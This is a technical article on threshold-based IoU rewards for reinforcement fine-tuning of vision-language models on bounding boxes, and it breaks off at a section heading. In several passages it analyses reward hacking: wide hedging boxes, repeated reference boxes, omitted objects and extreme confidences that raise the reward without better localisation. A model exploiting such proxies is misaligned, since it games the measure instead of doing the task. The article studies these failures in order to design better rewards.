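# Threshold rewards for bounding boxes and other structured outputs in reinforcement fine-tuning

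## Bounding boxes, overlap scores and reinforcement fine-tuning

A bounding box is an upright rectangle that marks where an object lies in an image. Vision-language models take in images and text and produce text. Given a photograph and the phrase "the dog on the left", such a model can answer with the coordinates of two opposite corners of the dog's bounding box. This task of finding the region that a phrase describes is called grounding. Object detection is the broader task of finding every object of certain categories. Since early 2025, developers have trained models for both tasks by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces several answers to one question, a program scores each answer, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score usually depends on how much the model's box overlaps an annotated one. Many recipes give no reward until the overlap reaches a threshold,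 and some raise that threshold during training. To judge whether this is a good idea, readers need to know how models write boxes, what the overlap score measures and how the training algorithm uses it.

### How a model writes a box

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, so a box must be written as a sequence of tokens. In *Pix2seq*, Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) showed that this works for object detection. They divided each axis of the image into numbered bins and trained a network to output five tokens per object, four for the corner coordinates and one for the category. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compares the ways later models write the coordinates. Some have a dedicated token for every value from 0 to 999, so a box takes four tokens. Others use ordinary number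 tokens, and the same box takes 15, counting separators. Pixel values can also be written one digit at a time, so that 1921 becomes 1, 9, 2, 1. *Hi-Token* (2026) gives each decimal place its own tokens. For 478, the hundreds token narrows the position to 400–499, the tens token narrows it to 470–479, and the ones token gives the exact value.

In many recipes the model reasons in words before it gives coordinates. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for the Pokémon that can perform Thunderbolt. The model first writes that this is Pikachu, in the bottom right corner, and ends with "(696,300),(999,999)". A program then has to extract these numbers from the answer and convert them back into a rectangle.

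It also has to read the coordinates in the right unit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL writes them in pixels, while its successor, Qwen3-VL, uses a scale from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) justifies the change by robustness to varying resolutions and aspect ratios. If the dog's box in a 640 × 480 image runs from (100, 100) to (300, 200) in pixels, it runs from (156, 208) to (469, 417) on the 0–1000 scale. A program that treats the second set of numbers as pixels finds no overlap with the correct box, because the top edge at 208 is below the correct box's bottom edge at 200.

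Supervised fine-tuning on annotated examples is the usual way to teach a model to write bounding boxes. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong tokens. Suppose the right edge of the dog's box is at 300, the model writes the number digit by digit, and it puts 60% on the correct digit and 40% on one wrong digit. If the wrong digit is a 1 in the last place, the box may come out one pixel too wide, and if it is a 6 in the first place, the box may come out two and a half times too wide. The loss at that digit is 0.51 in both cases. The same problem arises when each value is a single token. Jiang and colleagues point out that writing 32 where the annotation has 33 counts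 as completely wrong.

This problem comes more from the loss than from supervised training itself, and developers have found ways to address it. *PanoGrounder* (2025), a system for finding objects in 3D scenes, adds a loss term for the expected distance between the predicted and correct digits, with weights such as 100, 10 and 1 for the three decimal places. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes a similar fix, the Number Token Loss, for predicting numbers in general. *Jag* (2026) replaces number tokens with a small added component that outputs four continuous values, and its loss measures coordinate distance and overlap directly. Even with plain cross-entropy, Chen and colleagues reached an average precision of 43.0 on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, against 42.0 for two specialised detectors with comparable image encoders.

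Even with a distance-aware token loss, the model always continues from the correct preceding tokens during supervised training, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. The annotation also fixes the number of boxes. Jiang and colleagues blame this for the missed objects and repeated boxes that appear once the model runs on its own. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers that the model itself wrote, which requires a way to score a whole box.

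### Intersection over union and the 0.5 cutoff

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones.

The dog's box above is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 20,000. If the model's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low, from (120, 110) to (320, 210), the shared region is 180 × 90, or 16,200 pixels. Together the boxes cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,200 = 23,800 pixels, so the IoU is 16,200 / 23,800, about 0.68. The same error lowers the IoU much more for a smaller object. If the object is 40 × 20 pixels, the shared region is 20 × 10 and the IoU is 0.14.

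For grounding, where each question has one correct box, the usual test metric is Acc@τ, the share of predictions whose IoU reaches the threshold τ. The dog's box counts as correct under Acc@0.5 but not under Acc@0.75.

Detection needs a score that also covers missed objects and false alarms. Average precision ranks all predicted boxes of one category by the model's confidence. At each point in the ranking, it takes the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). A box is correct if its IoU with a real object passes the threshold, but a further box on the same object counts as false. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision, or mAP, is its mean over categories. COCO averages the result over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the dog's box would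 pass four of them.

The customary 0.5 threshold goes back to PASCAL VOC, a yearly object-recognition competition of the 2000s. Under its 2007 rules, a detection was correct if the overlap exceeded 50%. The organisers deliberately kept the figure low because the annotated boxes were themselves imprecise. For example, where to draw a box around a person with arms and legs spread is partly subjective. A training recipe that rewards boxes from 0.5 upwards therefore uses a threshold that was set to allow for rough annotation in a contest.

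The choice of IoU threshold can change which model ranks higher. Jiang and colleagues compared their vision-language model, Rex-Omni, with conventional detectors on COCO. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because language models rarely give the reliable confidence values that average precision requires. Rex-Omni scored higher than the detector DINO-R50 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (72.0 versus 68.8) but lower at 0.95 (15.9 versus 21.1).

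### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Reinforcement learning can use an IoU score computed by a program that reads box coordinates from the model's text, even though the program provides no gradient (the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters). Most recipes for boxes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network about the size of the model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline, which saves memory and computation.

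For one image and phrase, the current model samples a group of G answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A program gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose four sampled boxes have IoUs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the IoU. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then raises the probability of the two better answers and lowers that of the two worse ones. Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so if a box has three good coordinates and one bad one, training reinforces or discourages all four together. Only comparison over many samples can separate the good coordinates from the bad one.

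The size of the update has limits. Let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses, training maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a good answer brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model sampled it, and a bad answer brings none once it has fallen to 0.8 times. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point, and β sets the price of moving. Practice varies. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, set β to 0.04 for grounding and to 0 for detection, and *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematics, leaves the term out so that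 the model explores more freely. Group sizes vary too: 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and only eight in the box recipes of Shen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for any choice of threshold. It removes the scale of the rewards, so four boxes with IoUs of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, even though their differences are one-twentieth the size. It also gives extra weight to lopsided groups, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If rewards are 0 or 1 and one answer in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of 2.65. If four succeed, each of those four has an advantage of 1.

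When all rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* add a small constant to the denominator.) The group takes as much computation as any other but has no effect on which answers become more likely. The Qwen3-VL team, which trains with a different algorithm called SAPO, discards in advance multimodal questions on which all 16 sampled answers fail, and also those that the model gets right more than 90% of the time.

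### Rule-based rewards reach vision

GRPO does not specify where rewards come from. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to popularize rewards based on fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded mathematical answers that matched the known answer and programs that passed test cases. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the model getting better at the intended task.

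Vision researchers took up the idea within weeks. An early project, R1-V, applied GRPO to counting objects, and Shen and colleagues report that it helped a model with 3 billion parameters outperform one with 72 billion. Bounding boxes were an obvious next step, since grounding and detection datasets already include the correct answers. But as Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Vision-R1*, boxes differ from mathematical answers, which a program can mark right or wrong by comparing characters. A predicted box can be partly correct, so researchers have to decide how much reward to give for each degree of accuracy.

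Early results favoured reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary grounding data, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. They tested both versions on LISA-Grounding, whose questions require more reasoning than the training data did. Reinforcement learning scored 63.16 and supervised fine-tuning 54.82. But such gains need not mean tighter boxes. When Jiang and colleagues added a GRPO stage after supervised training, the F1 score on COCO rose from 68.2 to 72.0 at an IoU of 0.5 but only from 15.8 to 15.9 at 0.95. Precision at 0.5 rose by 6.2 points and recall by 1.7, which suggests that much of the improvement came from predicting fewer surplus boxes.

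Most recipes follow *DeepSeek-R1* in adding a format term to the location score, usually 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if not. Shen and colleagues require reasoning and answer in separate marked sections, with the box as four numbers in JSON. Zhan and colleagues also check that the numbers are possible coordinates. The format matters because without a readable box there is nothing to compare with the annotation. In one test of the model Qwen3.5 on 9,630 medical grounding questions, *Think Before You Locate* (2026) found a readable box in only 6,368 answers, so the scores mostly reflected format failures. Instead of a format term, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* relies on prompts that specify the format for each task.

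Adding the two terms can reinforce wrong coordinates. Suppose every box in a group of eight answers misses the object, but six answers are well formed and two are unreadable. The location term is zero for all eight, so the total reward is 1 for the six well-formed answers and 0 for the other two. Each of the six gets a positive advantage of 0.58, so training on this group reinforces their misplaced boxes as well as their layout.

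Even a well-formed box with a high IoU is only a proxy for what the user wants, which is a tight box around the right object. The scoring program can only compare the model's four numbers with an annotation, which may itself be loose. A box that cuts off 30% of a dog and a box that contains the whole dog with a wide margin can both have an IoU of 0.70, though only the first is useless for cropping the picture to the dog. If two people of equal size stand side by side and the phrase describes one of them, a box around both has an IoU of 0.5 but doesn't show that the model can tell them apart. Some questions in the Qwen3.5 test supply a reference box for an object and ask for the same object in another image. *Think Before You Locate* traces most of the model's score on this tracking task to answers that repeated the reference box. Such an answer overlaps the target whenever the object has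 barely moved, so a reward computed from IoU would reinforce it.

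## Ways to turn overlap into a reward

The scoring program computes the IoU of a sampled box, then converts that number into a reward. The conversion rule determines which differences between boxes affect training. In the formulas below, x is the IoU of one box and r(x) is its reward.

### Rewards for a single box

The pass/fail reward treats a box like the answer to a mathematics problem, either right or wrong:

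r(x) = 1 if x ≥ τ, otherwise 0

Some recipes require x > τ instead. This only affects boxes where x equals τ, such as the box around two people of equal size in the example above, which has an IoU of exactly 0.5.

The gated reward has the same cutoff but gives a passing box its IoU:

r(x) = x if x ≥ τ, otherwise 0

With τ = 0.5, the reward jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the threshold and then rises linearly to 1. *Visual-RFT* (Liu et al.) uses this form for object detection.

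A staircase reward has several cutoffs and stays flat between them. Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, trained a model for satellite and aerial images with these steps:

r(x) = 0.5 if x > 0.5, 0.6 if x > 0.6, 0.7 if x > 0.7, 1.0 if x > 0.8, otherwise 0

Each box earns the reward for the highest step it reaches. The top step is unusually large. Raising a box's overlap from 0.79 to 0.81 adds 0.3 to its reward, while going from 0.69 to 0.71 adds 0.1. The main text of the paper describes the reward as binary, and the steps appear only in the appendix. Reinforcement learning raised the model's grounding score from 59.21 to 64.52. It is unclear whether the steps helped, because half of the training questions were open-ended and had no boxes, and none of the reported comparisons changes the box reward.

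Another form uses two cutoffs, ξ₁ and ξ₂:

r(x) = 0 if x < ξ₁, x if ξ₁ ≤ x < ξ₂, 1 if x ≥ ξ₂

This is a gated reward with a ceiling. A box that reaches ξ₂ gets the full reward, and tightening it further doesn't increase the reward, which is reasonable if the annotations are no more accurate than that. Vision-R1 uses this map and changes the cutoffs during training.

The simplest graded reward is the raw IoU:

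r(x) = x

*Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw IoU as the reward for grounding. This reward has no cutoff, but it is still 0 for every box that misses the object completely, whether the box is five pixels away or in the opposite corner of the image.

Shen and colleagues also use the raw IoU as a reward in *VLM-R1*. For a single box, the accuracy reward is the IoU between the annotated box and the one extracted from the answer, and only the separate format reward is pass/fail. Some later papers describe the accuracy reward correctly, while others describe it as a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The confusion may come from the VLM-R1 code, which lets users plug in their own reward functions, so a model trained with it may have used a different reward from the paper's. Because the paper uses raw IoU, its advantage over supervised fine-tuning on LISA-Grounding is evidence for training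 on raw IoU, but not for or against thresholds.

Finally, a recipe can add a bonus for passing to the raw IoU. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EGM*, train small models to reason before they give a box, and reward them with

r(x) = αx + (1 − α)S

where S is 1 if x > 0.5 and otherwise 0. With α = 0.5, the reward climbs from 0 to 0.25 as the IoU approaches 0.5, jumps to 0.75, and climbs again to 1. Unlike a gated reward, this one still distinguishes between bad boxes and slightly less bad ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the RefCOCO grounding benchmarks from 88.8 to 91.4. The abstract calls the second figure an IoU, but it is Acc@0.5, the same quantity that the bonus rewards. The main experiments fix α at 0.5, so the gain can't be divided between the bonus and the IoU term.

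### Eight boxes under each reward

Suppose the model samples eight boxes for one phrase, with IoUs of 0.15, 0.32, 0.41, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.78. All eight answers are readable, so a format term would add the same amount to each and disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The table gives the advantage of each box, using τ = 0.5 for the gated reward and cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.75 for the two-cutoff map.

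| IoU | Pass/fail, τ = 0.5 | Pass/fail, τ = 0.75 | Gated | Staircase | Two cutoffs | Raw IoU | IoU plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.93 | −1.84 | −1.28 |
| 0.32 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.89 | −1.02 |
| 0.41 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.39 | −0.88 |
| 0.48 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.93 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
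| 0.52 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.66 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.22 | +0.83 |
| 0.55 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.75 | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.39 | +0.88 |
| 0.63 | +1.00 | −0.38 | +1.01 | +1.07 | +0.80 | +0.83 | +1.00 |
| 0.78 | +1.00 | +2.65 | +1.48 | +1.41 | +1.82 | +1.67 | +1.23 |

With a pass/fail reward at 0.5, the box at 0.52 gets the same reward as the one at 0.78. The boxes at 0.48 and 0.52 are almost equally good, yet training discourages the first as strongly as it reinforces the second. At a threshold of 0.75, only the best box passes, with an advantage of 2.65, but the box at 0.63 now gets the same −0.38 as the one at 0.15.

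A gated reward at 0.75 would produce the same column. Only one box would have a reward above zero, 0.78 instead of 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. A gated reward therefore adds information only when at least two boxes in the group reach the threshold.

Raw IoU gives the eight boxes eight different advantages, in the right order, but a small improvement in IoU raises the advantage only slightly. Going from 0.48 to 0.52 raises it by 0.22, compared with 2.00 under a pass/fail reward with a threshold between those values. With EGM's bonus, the same step raises it by 1.60, close to the gated reward's 1.63. The gated reward separates the four passing boxes more widely, by 0.82 from worst to best compared with 0.40 under EGM's reward, but EGM's reward also ranks the four failing boxes.

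### Which thresholds each reward favours

There is an exact relation between the raw IoU and the pass/fail reward. Take a single box with IoU x and let a threshold t move from 0 to 1. The box passes as long as t is at most x and fails from then on. Its pass/fail reward, drawn as a function of t, is therefore a rectangle of height 1 and width x, with area x:

x = ∫₀¹ [x ≥ t] dt

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Averaging both sides over many boxes turns the left side into the mean IoU and the bracket into the share of boxes that pass at t, which is Acc@t:

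mean IoU = ∫₀¹ Acc@t dt

This holds for the eight boxes. All eight pass at thresholds up to 0.15, seven pass from there to 0.32, six to 0.41, and so on. The areas add up to 0.15 × 1 + 0.17 × 7/8 + 0.09 × 6/8 + … + 0.15 × 1/8 = 0.48, the mean of the eight IoUs.

Any reward that starts at 0 and never falls as the IoU rises is a weighted mixture of pass/fail rewards with different thresholds. A jump in the reward puts weight on a single threshold, and a slope spreads weight over a range. Training on the raw IoU therefore amounts to training on all pass/fail rewards at once, with equal weight on every threshold. A single pass/fail reward puts all its weight on one threshold, and the other forms lie between these two extremes.

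| Reward | Where the weight lies |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail, τ = 0.5 | All on 0.5 |
| Gated, τ = 0.5 | Half on 0.5, half spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 |
| Staircase | 0.5 on 0.5, 0.1 on 0.6, 0.1 on 0.7, 0.3 on 0.8 |
| Two cutoffs, 0.5 and 0.75 | Half on 0.5, a quarter spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.75, a quarter on 0.75 |
| Raw IoU | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| IoU plus bonus, α = 0.5 | Half on 0.5, half spread evenly from 0 to 1 |

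The gated reward puts half of its weight on the 0.5 threshold, so it differs from the raw IoU more than it appears to. EGM's reward also puts half of its weight there.

These weights describe the average reward, but GRPO optimizes something slightly different because it rescales each group's rewards by their standard deviation. A threshold also has no effect on the advantages if every box in the group passes it or none does. In the group above, thresholds up to 0.15 and above 0.78 have no effect, whatever their weight.

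Results from Yu and colleagues are consistent with even weighting. After training on the raw IoU, their 2-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points on the RefCOCO validation set at a threshold of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.75 and 2.0 at 0.95. These figures include no matching run with a pass/fail reward, so they don't show that the raw IoU reward made the gains even.

The identity applies to testing as well. Ma (2026), in *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve*, uses it to argue against reporting a single threshold, because a method can raise Acc@t at one t and lower it at another. When Ma compared released grounding models on the same questions, the one with the best Acc@0.5 had the worst Acc@0.9. Ma also tested a method that processes part of the image a second time, zoomed in, before outputting a box. On the RefCOCO family of benchmarks, it raised Acc@0.5 by 0.82 points and left Acc@0.9 almost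 unchanged. Ma prefers to report the average accuracy over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is exactly the score that a staircase with ten equal steps at those thresholds would reward.

### Matching several boxes to several objects

When the task is to find every dog in a picture, both the answer and the annotation are lists of boxes. The program must decide which boxes to compare before it can compute any reward. Pairing boxes by their position in the lists would fail a perfect answer that lists the dogs from right to left when the annotation lists them from left to right. Pairing each predicted box with the annotated box it overlaps most would count five copies of one good box as five successes. Most recipes therefore use one-to-one matching, in which each annotated box can pair with at most one predicted box.

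Yu and colleagues choose the pairing with the highest total score, which for boxes is the total IoU. They find it with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems that avoids trying every combination. Taking the best pair first can miss this pairing when objects are close together. For example, if one person stands partly in front of another, their boxes might start 100 and 140 pixels from the left edge of the image, while the predicted boxes start at 115 and 80. If all four boxes are 100 pixels wide and differ only in horizontal position, the best single pair is 115 with 100. Taking it leaves 80 with 140, for a total IoU of 0.99, while the other pairing totals 1.27.

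| | Person at 100 | Person at 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted box at 115 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Predicted box at 80 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Matching the pair with an overlap of 0.74 first leaves the other box with an overlap of 0.25, so only one person counts as found at a threshold of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm instead chooses the pairs with overlaps of 0.60 and 0.67, so both people count as found.

After matching, the program still has to combine the pairs into one reward and account for missed objects and surplus boxes. A common choice is the F1 score at a threshold. If K predicted boxes and N annotated ones form H pairs that pass, it comes to

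F1 = 2H / (N + K)

F1 doesn't measure how tightly the passing boxes fit, so some recipes add a term for that. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a recipe for models that control robots, combines F1 with the quality of the matched boxes. For detection, Yu and colleagues start with an F1-based reward for the number of objects and add rewards for IoU and the correct category. Shen and colleagues use the mAP of the whole answer as the reward.

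*VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pass/fail reward for sets of boxes. Each matched pair with an IoU above 0.5 adds 1/max(N, K), so H passing pairs earn H/max(N, K). This equals F1 when the model predicts the right number of boxes and is lower otherwise, unless no pair passes and both are zero. Two more pass/fail tests check whether the distance between the box coordinates is under 10 pixels and whether a predicted point is within 30 pixels of the object's centre. VisionReasoner matches predicted boxes to true ones so that the pairs pass as many of the three tests as possible.

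For large objects, the pixel tests make this reward stricter than the IoU threshold alone. The dog's box from the previous section, 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low, has an IoU of 0.68 and passes the IoU test. But its coordinates are off by 15 pixels on average, so it fails the second test. For small objects, the IoU test is harder to pass. *Dr. Seg* (2026) replaces all three tests with continuous scores, using the raw IoU in place of the IoU test.

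The detection reward in *Visual-RFT* has three parts:

R = R_IoU + R_conf + R_format

The model gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. The program sorts the boxes by confidence, matches them to the annotated boxes, and sets the IoU to 0 for any box that is unmatched or has an IoU below τ. R_IoU applies the gated reward to a set of boxes by averaging the resulting IoUs over all n boxes in the answer.

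R_IoU divides by the number of predicted boxes, so it penalises surplus boxes but not missed objects. Suppose a picture has three dogs and the model outputs four boxes, three matched to the dogs with IoUs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and one on a bush. The table compares this answer with two shorter ones, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| Answer | F1 | VisionReasoner, IoU test | *Visual-RFT*, R_IoU |
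|---|---|---|---|
| All four boxes | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Only the boxes at 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Only the box at 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

All three scores improve when the model drops the two bad boxes. If it then drops a good one, F1 and the VisionReasoner score fall, but R_IoU rises to its highest value even though the model now misses two of the three dogs.

R_conf also encourages extreme confidences. It averages c over the boxes with a successful match and 1 − c over the rest, where c is the stated confidence. If a box has a 60% chance of matching, a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a confidence of 1 earns 0.6. The expected reward is highest when the model states 1 for boxes that are more likely than not to match and 0 for boxes that are less likely. Average precision depends on how the boxes are ranked by confidence, and confidences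 of only 0 and 1 give almost no ranking.

The recipe worked in Liu and colleagues' tests despite both flaws. With eight training images for each of eight COCO categories, *Visual-RFT* raised the mAP of a 2-billion-parameter model from 19.6 to 47.4, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 30.2. Missed objects lower mAP, so if the model did learn to leave some out, the gains elsewhere were much larger than the loss.

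## What goes wrong when a fixed threshold is too strict or too loose

If a threshold is too strict, almost no sampled box earns a reward, so the model learns nothing about location from most GRPO groups. If it is too loose, clearly different boxes earn the same reward. Papers that propose changing the threshold during training usually cite both problems, often calling them reward sparsity and reward ambiguity.

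### How often a group carries a signal

Under a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns from a group only if at least one answer passes and at least one fails. Suppose the model's boxes for one question pass with probability p, and the program samples G of them independently. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group is mixed, so it carries a signal with probability

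1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% |

With eight answers per group, most groups provide no training signal once the pass rate drops below about 8%. The formula is symmetric, so a threshold that 95% of boxes pass leaves as many groups without a signal as one that 5% pass. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that sorts problems by difficulty, aims for pass rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83% of eight-answer groups provide a signal.

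A mixed group doesn't need an even split to be useful. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G answers pass, the update on that question is

σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average direction of parameter change that makes the passing answers more likely, and s₋ is the same for the failing answers. With eight answers, σ is 0.50 when four pass and 0.33 when only one does. A strict threshold therefore does little harm on a question as long as at least one box passes, and most of the harm comes from groups in which none do.

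The formula uses the pass rate for a single question. Putting a dataset's average pass rate into it gives an upper limit on the share of groups with a signal, because the curve bends downwards everywhere. For example, if the model always passes half of the questions in a dataset and always fails the other half, the average pass rate is 50%, but no group carries a signal. Real datasets are less extreme. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick find that 44% of groups of eight carry no signal.

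*MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines reward sparsity as the case in which every answer in a group falls below the threshold. Before training, the paper's 3-billion-parameter model reached an IoU of 0.5 on 9.7% of the thyroid ultrasound images in the TN3K dataset, and 0.8 on 1.3%. If boxes sampled in training pass at the same rates, at most 56% of groups provide a learning signal at τ = 0.5 and at most 10% at τ = 0.8. Rewards this sparse slow learning but do not necessarily stop it, since a run with the threshold fixed at 0.5 still raised Acc@0.5 to 43.0.

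Pass rates also change during training. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics, reports that the share of questions on which every sampled answer is correct kept growing. A threshold that suits the model at the start can thus become too easy later, leaving most groups with no gradient. Groups can also lose their gradient when the samples lack variety. If the model writes nearly the same box eight times, all eight usually pass or fail together, however hard the question is. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links this kind of loss of variety to too much supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

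In recipes with a format term, a group can be silent about location and still change the model. Let L be the location reward, F the format reward and α the weight on location, so that the total is αL + (1 − α)F. If L is the same for every answer, it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − α:

Aᵢ = (Fᵢ − mean(F)) / std(F)

A format term with a weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect on such a group as one with a weight of 0.99. As in the earlier example with six well-formed answers and two unreadable ones, training reinforces the misplaced boxes in the well-formed answers. Once all answers are well formed, only the KL term still acts on the group, pulling the model back towards its starting point.

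### What a loose threshold lets through

The definition of IoU determines how inaccurate a box can be and still pass a threshold τ. If the predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, the intersection is 1 − d times the area of one box and the union is 1 + d times that area. The IoU is therefore (1 − d)/(1 + d), and the box passes as long as d is at most (1 − τ)/(1 + τ). If the predicted box contains the whole correct box, the IoU is the correct box's area divided by the predicted area, so the prediction can have up to 1/τ times the correct area. If the predicted box lies entirely inside the correct box, it needs to cover only a fraction τ of the correct area.

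| Threshold | Largest sideways shift, as a share of the width | Largest box around the object, as a multiple of the correct area | Smallest box inside the correct one, as a share of its area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | 3.33 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 1.43 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.11 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.01 | 99% |

With a threshold of τ = 0.5, a box can miss a third of the object or be twice the right area and still earn the same pass/fail reward as a perfect one. At 0.3, it can be more than three times the right area. Among boxes that pass, the reward doesn't favor the more accurate ones. *One RL to See Them All* (2025), which introduces the V-Triune training recipe, describes a run with a fixed threshold of 0.5 that improved quickly and then got worse, and attributes this to the ambiguity of the reward.

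A loose threshold can also favor a box that is too large over one that might be exactly right. Suppose an object is equally likely to fill either of two adjacent regions of equal size, and the model can't distinguish between the two cases. A box over both regions always has an IoU of 0.5, so it passes τ = 0.5 and earns a pass/fail reward of 1 every time. A box around one region has an IoU of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is only 0.5.

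GRPO updates the model based on this difference. Suppose the model samples eight boxes for each question, three around the left place, three around the right place and two around both. When the object is on the left, the three left boxes and the two wide ones pass at τ = 0.5. When it is on the right, the three right boxes and the two wide ones pass. The table gives the advantages and their averages over the two questions.

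| Box | Object on the left, τ = 0.5 | Object on the right, τ = 0.5 | Average, τ = 0.5 | Average, τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left place | +0.77 | −1.29 | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Right place | −1.29 | +0.77 | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Both places | +0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.77 |

At τ = 0.5, training makes the box over both places more likely and the other two less likely. If the model ends up covering both places every time, every box in every group passes, and the reward no longer corrects this. At τ = 0.7, training instead makes the box over both places less likely and the other two more likely.

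The pass/fail reward favors the wide box even when the model has a good guess about where the object is. If the model is 90% sure that the object is on the left, committing to the left earns 0.9 on average, while the wide box earns 1. A gated reward at the same threshold gives the wide box only 0.5, so committing to one side earns more on average once the model is more than 50% sure.

Requiring an IoU strictly above 0.5 rejects a wide box covering two possible places for the object if those places just touch, but not if they overlap slightly. Lower thresholds allow more of this hedging. At τ = 0.3, a box covering three adjacent, equal-sized places always passes, because its IoU is 0.33 whichever place is correct. With two such places, a box of the right size centred on the line between them also always passes, and it looks like an ordinary, slightly misplaced answer.

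When the task is to find several objects, a loose threshold also encourages extra guesses. The F1 reward is 2H/(N + K), where H is the number of passing pairs, N the number of annotated boxes and K the number of predicted boxes. An extra box raises K by one and, if it matches an object not yet found, raises H by one. Adding the box therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of passing is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.6, the chance must be more than 30%, which is easier to reach with a lower threshold.

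*EviRover* (2026) sets its threshold below 0.5 so that roughly placed boxes earn some reward early in training. To discourage coarse guesses, it multiplies each match's credit by a power of its IoU. In an F1-style reward, an extra box that earns credit c instead of 1 raises the score only if c exceeds half of the current score, so a weak match can lower the total.

### Pixels and annotators limit how strict a threshold can be

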